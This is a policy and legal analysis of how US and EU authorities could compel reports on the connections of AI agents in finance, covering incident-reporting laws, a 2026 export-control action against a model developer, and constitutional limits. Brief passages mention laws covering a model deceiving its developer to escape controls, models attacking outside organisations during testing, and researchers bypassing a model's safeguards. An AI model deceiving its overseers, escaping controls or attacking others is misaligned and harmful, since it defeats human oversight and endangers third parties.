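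The case for designation is strongest for a developer that sells models directly to many large banks for payments or trading, and weaker for one whose models mostly draft emails, even if more banks use them. To tell them apart, authorities need to know which functions depend on each model. The trade association techUK asked for some of the same information in *Agents of Change* (2026), calling for greater transparency from technology providers and more mapping of dependencies by financial firms. Regulators could begin by asking the largest banks which models their payment agents use, without waiting for the Treasury to designate a developer.

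## Reports triggered by an incident or a model release

Several laws require firms to report incidents without being asked, and supervisors sometimes learn from these reports what an agent connects to. An incident report can describe how a fault passed from one firm to another, which a register of suppliers can't do. Developers also have to give some information when they release a new model. In June 2026, the US government restricted who could use two of one developer's models, then obtained promises of further information from that developer.

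### Duties to report incidents

The table compares seven duties under six laws. NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive. CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) will enforce. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

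| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | First deadline | Must the report name the cause or suppliers? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Cause, under the code | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harm | Provider must investigate the cause; no list of suppliers | In practice, from December 2027 |
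| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firms, to national authorities | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it | Cause, and whether a supplier was the source | Applies |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Firms in important sectors, to national cybersecurity bodies | 24 hours | Likely cause; no list of suppliers | Applies through national laws |
| CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure firms, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Weaknesses and methods that attackers used | Awaiting a final rule |
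| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only a short description | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new state office | 72 hours | Only a short description | From 1 January 2027 |

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but firms don't have to report under it until CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed its statutory deadline and then hoped to finish by September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still there on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public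 catalogue of hackers' techniques, to its incident form. The new fields therefore help a firm describe an attack but not an unintended fault.

The definitions of an incident matter as much as the deadlines. The AI Act classes an incident as serious if an AI system's failure directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

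California's definition is much narrower. It covers deaths and injuries that result from a developer losing control of a model, or from someone tampering with or stealing its weights. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York amended it to bring it closer to California's law.

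In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models attacked outside organisations during testing. Nobody was injured, so California's law would probably apply only if a model had deceived its developer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. It also calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. If one of those inputs was a message from another firm's agent, a thorough report would mention it.

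DORA's reporting form comes closest to recording a dependency. It has a field for whether the incident originated with a third-party provider or another financial firm, and a bank must explain the root cause in its final report. Banks report under DORA instead of NIS2, but many cloud companies and managed service providers report under NIS2.

Other financial rules fill some of the gaps. Since 2022, US banks have had to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted their business, or is reasonably likely to. The rule doesn't prescribe what the notice must contain, and banks can give it by phone. In the UK, a designated critical third party must report serious disruption of a systemic service to the financial regulators and to the firms that use it.

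### One faulty message and seven duties

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, the florist's agent in the five-link example sends the bank's agent a garbled invoice. The bank's agent misreads it as an instruction about the layout of its payment list. It then takes each account number from the line below the correct one, so every payee's money goes to the next payee. When someone notices at 9 a.m., the agent has already misdirected 2,000 payments. No hacker is involved, and both agents' computers are working normally.

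The bank must report under DORA only if the incident is major. Under the Commission's criteria, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion or crosses at least two thresholds. The thresholds include affecting more than 10 per cent of the service's average daily transactions and causing more than €100,000 in costs and losses. If the agent normally makes 15,000 payments a day for the bank's business customers, the 2,000 errors are about 13 per cent of the daily total. Recovering the money costs €150,000, so the incident crosses both thresholds and is major.

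Article 23 of DORA applies the same reporting rules to payment incidents "whether ICT-related or not". This largely defeats any argument the bank might make that the incident wasn't ICT-related because nobody compromised the security of its systems.

If the bank classifies the incident at 3 p.m., it has until 7 p.m. to send the first notification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification and a final report a month later. The field for the source of the incident would not identify the florist, which is neither the bank's technology supplier nor a financial firm. The florist's agent would appear only in the bank's written account of the cause, and only if the bank had kept the message and could tell who sent it.

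None of the other six duties would clearly apply:

- **AI Act, Article 55.** A few thousand misdirected payments, most of them recoverable, are probably not serious harm to property. The model's developer may also never hear about them.
- **AI Act, Article 73.** In March 2027 this duty doesn't yet apply in practice. Later it would apply only if the vendor had added the credit-scoring feature and the harm was serious.
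- **NIS2.** The bank reports under DORA instead, and a small florist is outside the directive. The vendor might be covered as a cloud provider, but it could say that its own service never failed.
- **CIRCIA.** Even with a final rule in force, the Act defines an incident as something that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority". A garbled invoice from a genuine payee doesn't fit well.
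- **SB 53 and the RAISE Act.** Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

If a criminal had taken over the florist's agent and sent the message deliberately, a US bank would have had a much stronger reason to report under CIRCIA, because CIRCIA's statutory criteria include disruption through a compromised supplier. If the agent had misdirected only 1,000 payments, the incident would not have reached DORA's transaction threshold. A bank covered by DORA would then have had to report it only if it crossed another threshold, for example by affecting customers in two member states.

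This second change could hide a widespread problem. The florist's agent may be a standard product that thousands of small firms use. If a faulty update made every copy send garbled invoices, 50 banks might each misdirect a few hundred payments and none would have to report. Even if all 50 did report, each would describe the agent in its own words, and some supervisors would need to notice that "supplier's billing bot" and "external invoicing agent" were the same product.

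### Information before a model's release

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report before or when they make a new frontier model available. The report must cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions, and the languages and types of output it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to list the model's cloud hosts or the tools and agents it can use.

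President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The departments had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners.

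The order covers access to the model itself. Officials could connect a model to a set of tools and see how well it breaks into a test network, but they would not learn which banks or hospitals planned to use it. The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. A developer might mention a weak point in a widely used agent tool there, but it does not have to.

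The government has not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework could contain questions about a model's connections, but there is no public evidence that it does.

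Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed statutory authority to impose one, either from an existing law, which the order doesn't invoke, or from a new one.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department invoked existing statutes. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

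On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

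The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 took effect as soon as the letter arrived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both affected models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

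On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed in return to inform the government of any malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's list of commitments includes giving the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant ways around those safeguards, and advance copies of its threat reports.

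This duty is close to a reporting power, but it rests on Lutnick's letter and the threat of a new licence requirement rather than on an act of Congress. A report on malicious activity could reveal connections after the event, for instance if attackers had used Fable 5 to run agents against a bank, but it would not list the connections of agents doing ordinary work.

Other developers may be making similar deals. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action against Anthropic made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only. It cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a full release on 8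 July.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on developers, who had just seen a competitor lose a product for almost three weeks. It is less persuasive as a description of a system, because the evidence comes from two companies in one month and OpenAI called its own restriction a short-term step. But even an informal arrangement is useful for mapping dependencies. The government got OpenAI's list of partners before the general release, which gave it a little information about who would depend on the new model.

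### Could permission depend on disclosing connections?

The government could ask a developer for a list of connections under the voluntary framework without any new law, but the order creates no penalty for refusing. To make the list compulsory, officials would need the power to withhold permission and a legal basis for making the list a condition of that permission.

Export licences are the most obvious candidate for a reporting requirement. The US Department of Commerce often attaches conditions to them, and some of its rules already grant permission in return for information. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one such Bureau of Industry and Security rule from 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences to send advanced AI chips to five more countries, including Brazil and Singapore, but exempts certain sales to companies headquartered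 in the United States if the exporter reports them.

Under the same rule, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A cloud host therefore has to find out who owns its largest customers, which some hosts previously ignored, but it doesn't have to find out what agents those customers run.

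Extending this approach from chips to models raises the question of what counts as an export. The letter to Anthropic treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Bureau had said the opposite about cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress is considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power, though they may only want to remove doubt.

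The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, for a foreign national inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Commerce might reply that a user can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, which is called distillation. But the rules don't treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a release, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By that analogy, the possibility of distillation doesn't make a chat with a model a release either.

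The critics' reading of the current rules, that access isn't an export, is the better one. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in June on similar grounds. If a court agreed, Commerce could not require a licence for access or attach conditions to one.

Commerce would be in a stronger position if a developer sent the weights themselves to a data centre abroad, because the weights are the model. It could reasonably require the developer to name the host and location to get a licence, which would reveal link 3. But the November rule removed the existing control category for model weights, so Commerce would first need another basis for requiring a licence, such as a new category or a letter to the developer.

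The condition would also have to serve the purpose of the controls. The regulation cited in the Anthropic letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. On that basis, Commerce could ask which foreign companies build agents on a model, or which ones have connected it to hacking tools. It would have trouble justifying questions about which company register an American bank consults, or whose agent sends the bank invoices, because those links involve no export if everyone concerned is American.

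Commerce could act quickly if it had a valid basis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore demand information about banks' connections before banking supervisors could say they already held some of it. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, by contrast, the government must check for existing data first. Section 705 also lets Commerce ask for information without withholding anything, so it would usually be the simpler choice while it remains in force.

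Congress could settle the matter with a statute that makes release conditional on disclosure, and some of the bills now before it would give a regulator a say over releases. But even a clear statute would produce an incomplete list of connections, because most don't exist on release day. A developer can name its cloud hosts, the tools it supplies and the companies that will resell the model, but not the bank whose vendor will adopt the model four months later. A useful statute would need to require updates after release, so the release would no longer be the main trigger for reporting.

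### Connections that never fail

Event-based reports are good at showing the path an error took. In the March example, the bank could use its final report to trace the error from the florist's message to the payment list and then to 2,000 wrong accounts, steps that no contract lists. The report could also expose mistakes in other records. If a bank blamed an outage on a developer missing from its DORA register, the supervisor would know that the register needed correcting.

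To trace such a path, firms need records from before they knew anything was wrong. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. An investigator who asked for the data within that period might find the faulty message among the requests the bank's agent sent to the model.

A connection that works produces no incident reports, however many firms depend on it. Suppose 40 banks' payment agents run on the same model, which has never had a long outage. Supervisors would have no incident reports about it until the first long outage, when they might receive 40 in a day, after the payments had already stopped. They would regularly receive reports about a small vendor whose product fails every month. An official who ranked suppliers by the number of reports would put the vendor first and might leave out the model's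 developer entirely.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how little becomes public even after a failure. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Legion LegalTech's reliance on it is public because the company went to court, but most of the other businesses that lost access had no duty to tell anyone.

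## Constitutional and procedural limits on compelled reporting

A firm that receives a demand for information can challenge it in court. In the US, it can argue that the demand goes beyond what the statute allows, that it violates the Constitution, or that the agency skipped a required procedure. These objections are available whichever statute the agency used, and firms in the EU can make similar ones.

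### The Morton Salt test

US courts have long given agencies wide freedom to demand information. The leading case began when a federal court ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. About four years after the producers reported that they had complied, the FTC ordered them to report again, this time including their prices and terms of sale since January 1944. It relied on section 6(b), the power it has since used to study AI companies. Two companies refused, calling the order a "fishing expedition" because the FTC had not accused them of any new violation.

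In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a reporting order even while assuming that the companies were right to call it a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. A demand is lawful if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks reasonably relevant information.

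Companies have few other defences. Unlike people, they can't refuse to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects corporate records only against demands that are too vague or too broad, as the Supreme Court held in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946). Courts may still enforce a broad demand if the material is relevant. In *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961), the Eighth Circuit enforced subpoenas that a lower court had narrowed, because the material was relevant to the conspiracy the FTC had alleged.

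Jackson did recognise that an inquiry can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to its subject, that it exceeds the agency's power. One salt company warned that the FTC might next make carmakers file actual cars with their reports, and he agreed that the agency could not lawfully go nearly that far. But he expected firms to ask the agency for reasonable terms before they went to court. A bank that had to report every web address its agent contacted should therefore show the agency what this would cost before going to court, and perhaps offer monthly totals instead.

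### Who interprets the statute

Statutes are often unclear about how much authority an agency has. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by herring fishermen to a rule that made them pay for observers who collected data on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

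Under *Loper Bright*, Commerce can't expect deference if it claims that a survey of shopping agents helps to administer the Defense Production Act, whose purpose critics of the 2024 survey already disputed. But the ruling still allows Congress to leave choices to an agency by using flexible words such as "appropriate", and section 705 covers information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act. A judge would decide how far the Act extends, but would probably let Commerce choose its questions within those limits.

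The major questions doctrine makes very broad claims of legal authority harder to defend. It requires an agency or president to have clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of great economic or political consequence. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from forcing a national shift away from coal, and in 2023 to stop the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

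A recent tariff case bears on the emergency and national security laws that an agency might use to demand reports. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that this power does not include taxing imports. Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson saw no need for the doctrine, and the main dissent favoured an exception for foreign affairs. The doctrine now looks "more tenuous", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). A company fighting a survey under the Defense Production Act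 could cite Roberts's view, but a lower court wouldn't have to follow it.

Another passage, which all six justices in the majority joined, may help companies more. Roberts wrote that no president had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA, and that this was "strong evidence that it does not exist". In *Morton Salt*, Jackson had written that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. The two statements are compatible, because long disuse can suggest that Congress never granted the power. Commerce has a record of conducting industrial surveys under the Defense Production Act, but no comparable record of making every business log its software's connections.

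A clause of IEEPA lets the president require records and sworn reports about the transactions the Act covers. The tariff ruling dealt with a separate clause and did not decide how far the president can demand information. In a declared emergency, the government might use the reporting clause to ask about an American firm's dealings with a foreign cloud host, but it couldn't ask about contacts between two American firms' agents if no foreigner had an interest in the transaction.

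### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post notices about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held 5–4 that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made the centres deliver the state's message. Such a law normally faces strict scrutiny and must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling public interest. Courts are more lenient about rules on commercial speech, especially those that only require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its products.

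Judge Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, applied strict scrutiny to another California law. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state attorney general on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories. Smith considered these reports to be opinions on political questions, not commercial speech. The law did not survive even though the reports went to an official. But they were also meant for the public, so the case doesn't settle whether a state can require reports that only officials see. Smith did not decide whether California could make companies file their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. A list of the tools an agent calls is much closer to those disclosures than to a definition of hate speech.

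Judge Koh (2025), in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, considered an Oregon law that made drug companies report pricing information to a state agency. The reports are commercial speech because they contain economic information about particular products on the market, according to a summary of the ruling that the industry association, PhRMA (2026), attached to its petition for Supreme Court review.

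A climate case from November 2026, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is the closest analogy to a map of dependencies. It concerns a California law that requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the law's three categories of emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own sources, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity and heating it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions by its suppliers and customers.

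The appeals court allowed California to require the Scope 1 and 2 reports, which it treated as commercial speech. It found that requiring Scope 3 reports was likely unconstitutional because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

By analogy, a state could probably make the bank in the five-link example publish the name of its agent's vendor. It might also be able to make the bank name the model, since buying access to a model resembles buying electricity. It would have more trouble making the bank publish the model's host or the services the payee's agent uses. The contact between the two agents is harder to classify, because it is part of the bank's own operations even though the payee's agent is not. The ruling is preliminary and came from a divided panel, so it may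 not last.

Confidential reports to an agency are safer than public ones because firms don't have to deliver a message to customers or investors, but they can still raise objections. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, to go to federal court to challenge a New Jersey subpoena for information about its donors. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes Justice Gorsuch's view that such demands "chill" freedom of association even when only officials will see the names. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) that the injury arose as soon as the state issued the subpoena.

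A log of every contact made by a charity's AI fundraising agent could reveal the charity's donors, and a similar log from a newspaper could reveal its sources. A bank's list of AI suppliers reveals no political association.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the EPA research data to get approval for its pesticides. Whether the company had a claim depended on the legal protections in force when it submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute protected trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 applicants had notice under the statute that the agency might disclose their data, so a company that still applied had no claim. A company with a valid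 claim could get compensation but could not block disclosure.

Section 705's confidentiality rule resembles the promise in force from 1972 to 1978. If Commerce collected vendors' customer lists under that rule and then published them, it might owe the vendors money. Their claim would be weaker if a new statute provided in advance that the lists would be public, but it might still succeed. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, even though the companies knew about the law before they filed.

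AI companies have begun to use these arguments. xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the takings claim was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", so a more detailed complaint might do better. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by supporters of the law, predicted a decision later in the year.

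### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act's rule on asking ten or more firms identical questions applies to other federal agencies as well as the FTC. It also covers orders to keep records or inform third parties. The agency must estimate the burden, publish its plan and accept comments for 60 days. It then sends the plan to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which has up to 60 days to decide. The whole process can take just over four months. Approval lasts up to three years. In an emergency the Office can act faster, but the approval then lasts at most 180 days.

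If an agency skips the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires, it can't penalise a firm for failing to answer its questions. The Act exempts investigations of particular firms, but not studies of a whole industry. If OMB refuses approval, the FTC's commissioners can override the refusal by majority vote, but the Department of Commerce can't.

Limiting a survey to nine firms doesn't always avoid the Act. Under the Office's rules, an agency must count every firm it asks within 12 months, plus any independent firm the recipients are likely to pass the questions to. If nine vendors had to forward the questions to their model developers, the total would be more than nine. The rules also presume that a survey of most of an industry involves ten or more firms. There are so few leading AI developers that even a short list of recipients could trigger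 this presumption.

### Limits in EU law

The EU's principle of proportionality requires a demand for information to be suitable for its aim and to go no further than necessary. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a very long questionnaire because the European Commission had described its suspicions so vaguely that neither the cement company nor a court could tell whether the questions were necessary. The EU standard is stricter than the one in *Morton Salt*, where the FTC needed no suspicion.

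EU law also gives companies some protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and documents, even if they help to prove that it broke the law, but need not give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. This competition-law principle would probably apply to requests under the AI Act too, since the Commission can fine developers for breaches. A developer would then have to say which outside systems its agent reached on 3 March, but could refuse to explain why it had failed to assess the risk beforehand.

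Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. They may request only data strictly necessary to assess the risks of AI systems and exercise their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. This makes it difficult to combine information from separate investigations into a permanent record of what AI systems depend on and connect to. For example, an authority that obtained a list of a vendor's tools to check one product would have to delete the list afterwards instead of adding it to a register.

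### Two sample demands

Suppose a US agency orders each of 12 named model developers to list the ten agent products that sent the most requests to its models last quarter. The agency would receive at most 120 entries and keep them confidential. Suppose another agency orders every business to log every contact between its agents and outside systems, and to hand over the logs on request. The table shows how each demand would fare under US law, and under EU law if a European authority made it.

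| Limit | Ten largest integrations of 12 developers | Every agent contact of every business |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's authority | Strong under section 6(b); under section 705, depends on a link to national defence | Weak under section 705; section 6(b) does not expressly cover new logs |
| Definiteness | Satisfied, since the order defines "largest" | Satisfied only if the order defines "agent" and "contact" precisely |
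| Relevance | Strong for a study of concentration | Weak for most contacts |
| Major questions | Unlikely to apply | A serious obstacle |
| Compelled speech | Little risk | Serious risk for charities, newspapers and political groups |
| Trade secrets | Little risk while the lists stay confidential | More secrets, and more chances of a leak |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | Needs approval, because there are 12 firms | Needs approval, and the burden is hard to justify |
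| EU proportionality | Likely to pass if the authority explains its purpose | Likely to fail |

Delay is the main obstacle to compelling reports from the 12 developers. The agency might have to wait four months or more for approval, and by then the largest integrations could have changed.

The order to every business would cost far more. The US has roughly six million businesses with employees. If each spent 20 hours a year on its logs, at $50 an hour, the total would be $6 billion a year. In the tariff case, Roberts cited "billions of dollars in compliance costs" as the stakes of an earlier major questions case.

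In the EU, a demand for such logs would also resemble a data retention law that the Court of Justice struck down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). That law made telecoms companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and messages for at least six months. An agent's log would be less revealing if it left out individual payees.

### Whether courts would accept a broad demand

To defend the order to every business, the government could first cite *Morton Salt* and the later rulings that breadth alone doesn't defeat a relevant demand. It could argue that the agency would only be collecting information, whereas the major questions cases mostly concerned orders that changed what people had to do or pay. Businesses already keep records of nearly every payment for tax purposes, and in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to keep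 copies of customers' cheques and report large cash transactions. The government could add that software can write an agent's log automatically, so the cost might be well below $6 billion.

Opponents would reply that Congress specifically authorised those records. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 to make tens of millions of companies report their owners, and the Treasury still exempted domestic companies in 2025. Section 705 contains no comparable instruction about software. Opponents could also point out that the agency could study most of the risk with a sample, or with totals from large firms.

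Under the existing statutes, opponents have the better argument against a requirement to log every contact. Their argument is much weaker against a large but targeted demand, such as one requiring the 50 largest banks to report monthly which outside services their payment agents used. Many of the cases also let a court enforce part of a demand, so an agency that asked for too much might still get the useful part.

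Congress could answer the objection about authority by expressly requiring every business, by statute, to keep such logs. A newspaper could still argue that the First Amendment protects its agent's contacts with confidential sources.

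## Which agent connections the powers reach, and where the gaps lie

Even a demand that would survive in court can cover only the links that the agency's statute lets it ask about. The table compares how the powers apply to the five links of the bank's payment agent. In this example, the agent pays invoices for the bank's business customers, the bank considers this a critical function, and the agent doesn't assess anyone's credit.

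"Reached" means a firm must disclose the link if the power is used as its text allows. "Arguably" means the answer depends on a disputed reading, on facts the example leaves open, or on records that may not exist.

| Power | 1. Bank to vendor | 2. Vendor to developer | 3. Model to cloud host | 4. Agent to company register | 5. Agent to payee's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 (US) | Arguably: payments must matter to national defence | Arguably: same test | Arguably: same test | Arguably: totals are easier to justify than logs | Arguably: from the bank, hardly from a florist |
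| Proposed quarterly AI reports (US, dormant) | Not reached: the bank trains no models | Arguably: the developer might have to name customers | Arguably: if the host holds the weights | Not reached: covers building models, not using them | Not reached: same reason |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) (US) | Reached: the vendor names its customers | Reached: the vendor names the developer | Reached: the developer or host answers | Arguably: logs may not exist, or the bank may hold them | Arguably: same, and the payee is hard to identify |
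| Office of Financial Research (US) | Reached: the bank names the vendor | Arguably: if the bank knows | Arguably: if the bank knows | Arguably: must bear on financial stability | Arguably: same test |
| Bank Service Company Act (US) | Reached: the bank notifies its regulator | Arguably: if the model does the bank's work | Arguably: same condition | Arguably: on a literal reading of "or otherwise" | Not reached: the payee's agent does no work for the bank |
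| Export licence conditions (US) | Not reached: no export | Arguably: if the vendor is foreign | Arguably: if the weights go abroad | Not reached: no export | Not reached: no export |
| Frontier-model laws (California, New York) | Not reached: reports don't list customers | Not reached: same reason | Not reached: reports don't list hosts | Not reached: short incident descriptions only | Not reached: same reason |
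| AI Act, documentation for vendors (EU) | Not reached: the bank only uses the agent | Reached: but only the vendor gets the documents | Not reached: the developer needn't name its host | Not reached: the documents describe the model | Not reached: same reason |
| AI Act, written agreements with suppliers (EU) | Not reached: covers suppliers, not customers | Arguably: if the agent becomes high-risk | Arguably: if the duty extends up the chain | Arguably: on the broad reading | Not reached: the payee supplies nothing |
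| AI Act, Commission requests to developers (EU) | Not reached: the developer may not know the bank | Arguably: must bear on the developer's compliance | Arguably: same test | Arguably: for types of tool, or one incident | Arguably: for one incident |
| AI Act, national authorities (EU) | Arguably: must bear on the product's compliance | Arguably: same test | Arguably: harder to justify | Arguably: if the agent is high-risk and logs the contact | Arguably: same conditions |
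| DORA registers (EU) | Reached: there is a contract | Reached: the developer supports a critical function | Reached: so does the host | Not reached: a free lookup has no supply contract | Not reached: the payee isn't a supplier |
| DORA incident reports (EU) | Arguably: if the vendor caused a major incident | Arguably: if the developer did | Arguably: if the host did | Arguably: in the account of the cause | Arguably: in the account of the cause |
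| Oversight of critical suppliers (EU and UK) | Not reached: the vendor isn't designated | Arguably: if a designated cloud company resells the model | Arguably: the host may say it serves only the developer | Arguably: from the host's logs | Arguably: the logs may not identify the payee |

Four powers reach the bank's link to its vendor, three reach its link to the developer, and two reach its link to the cloud host. None clearly reaches the company register or the payee's agent. Only section 6(b) and the DORA registers reach all three suppliers. The FTC would have to start a new study to use section 6(b) this way, while EU banks already file their registers every year.

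### Contracts and computing thresholds

Links 4 and 5 are hard to reach mainly because the laws that require the most detailed lists of suppliers apply to contracts. Under DORA, for example, the bank must list a paid data feed from a company register but not free lookups on the register's website. The free lookups are riskier, because the website's owner guarantees no particular level of service and can block the agent without notice.

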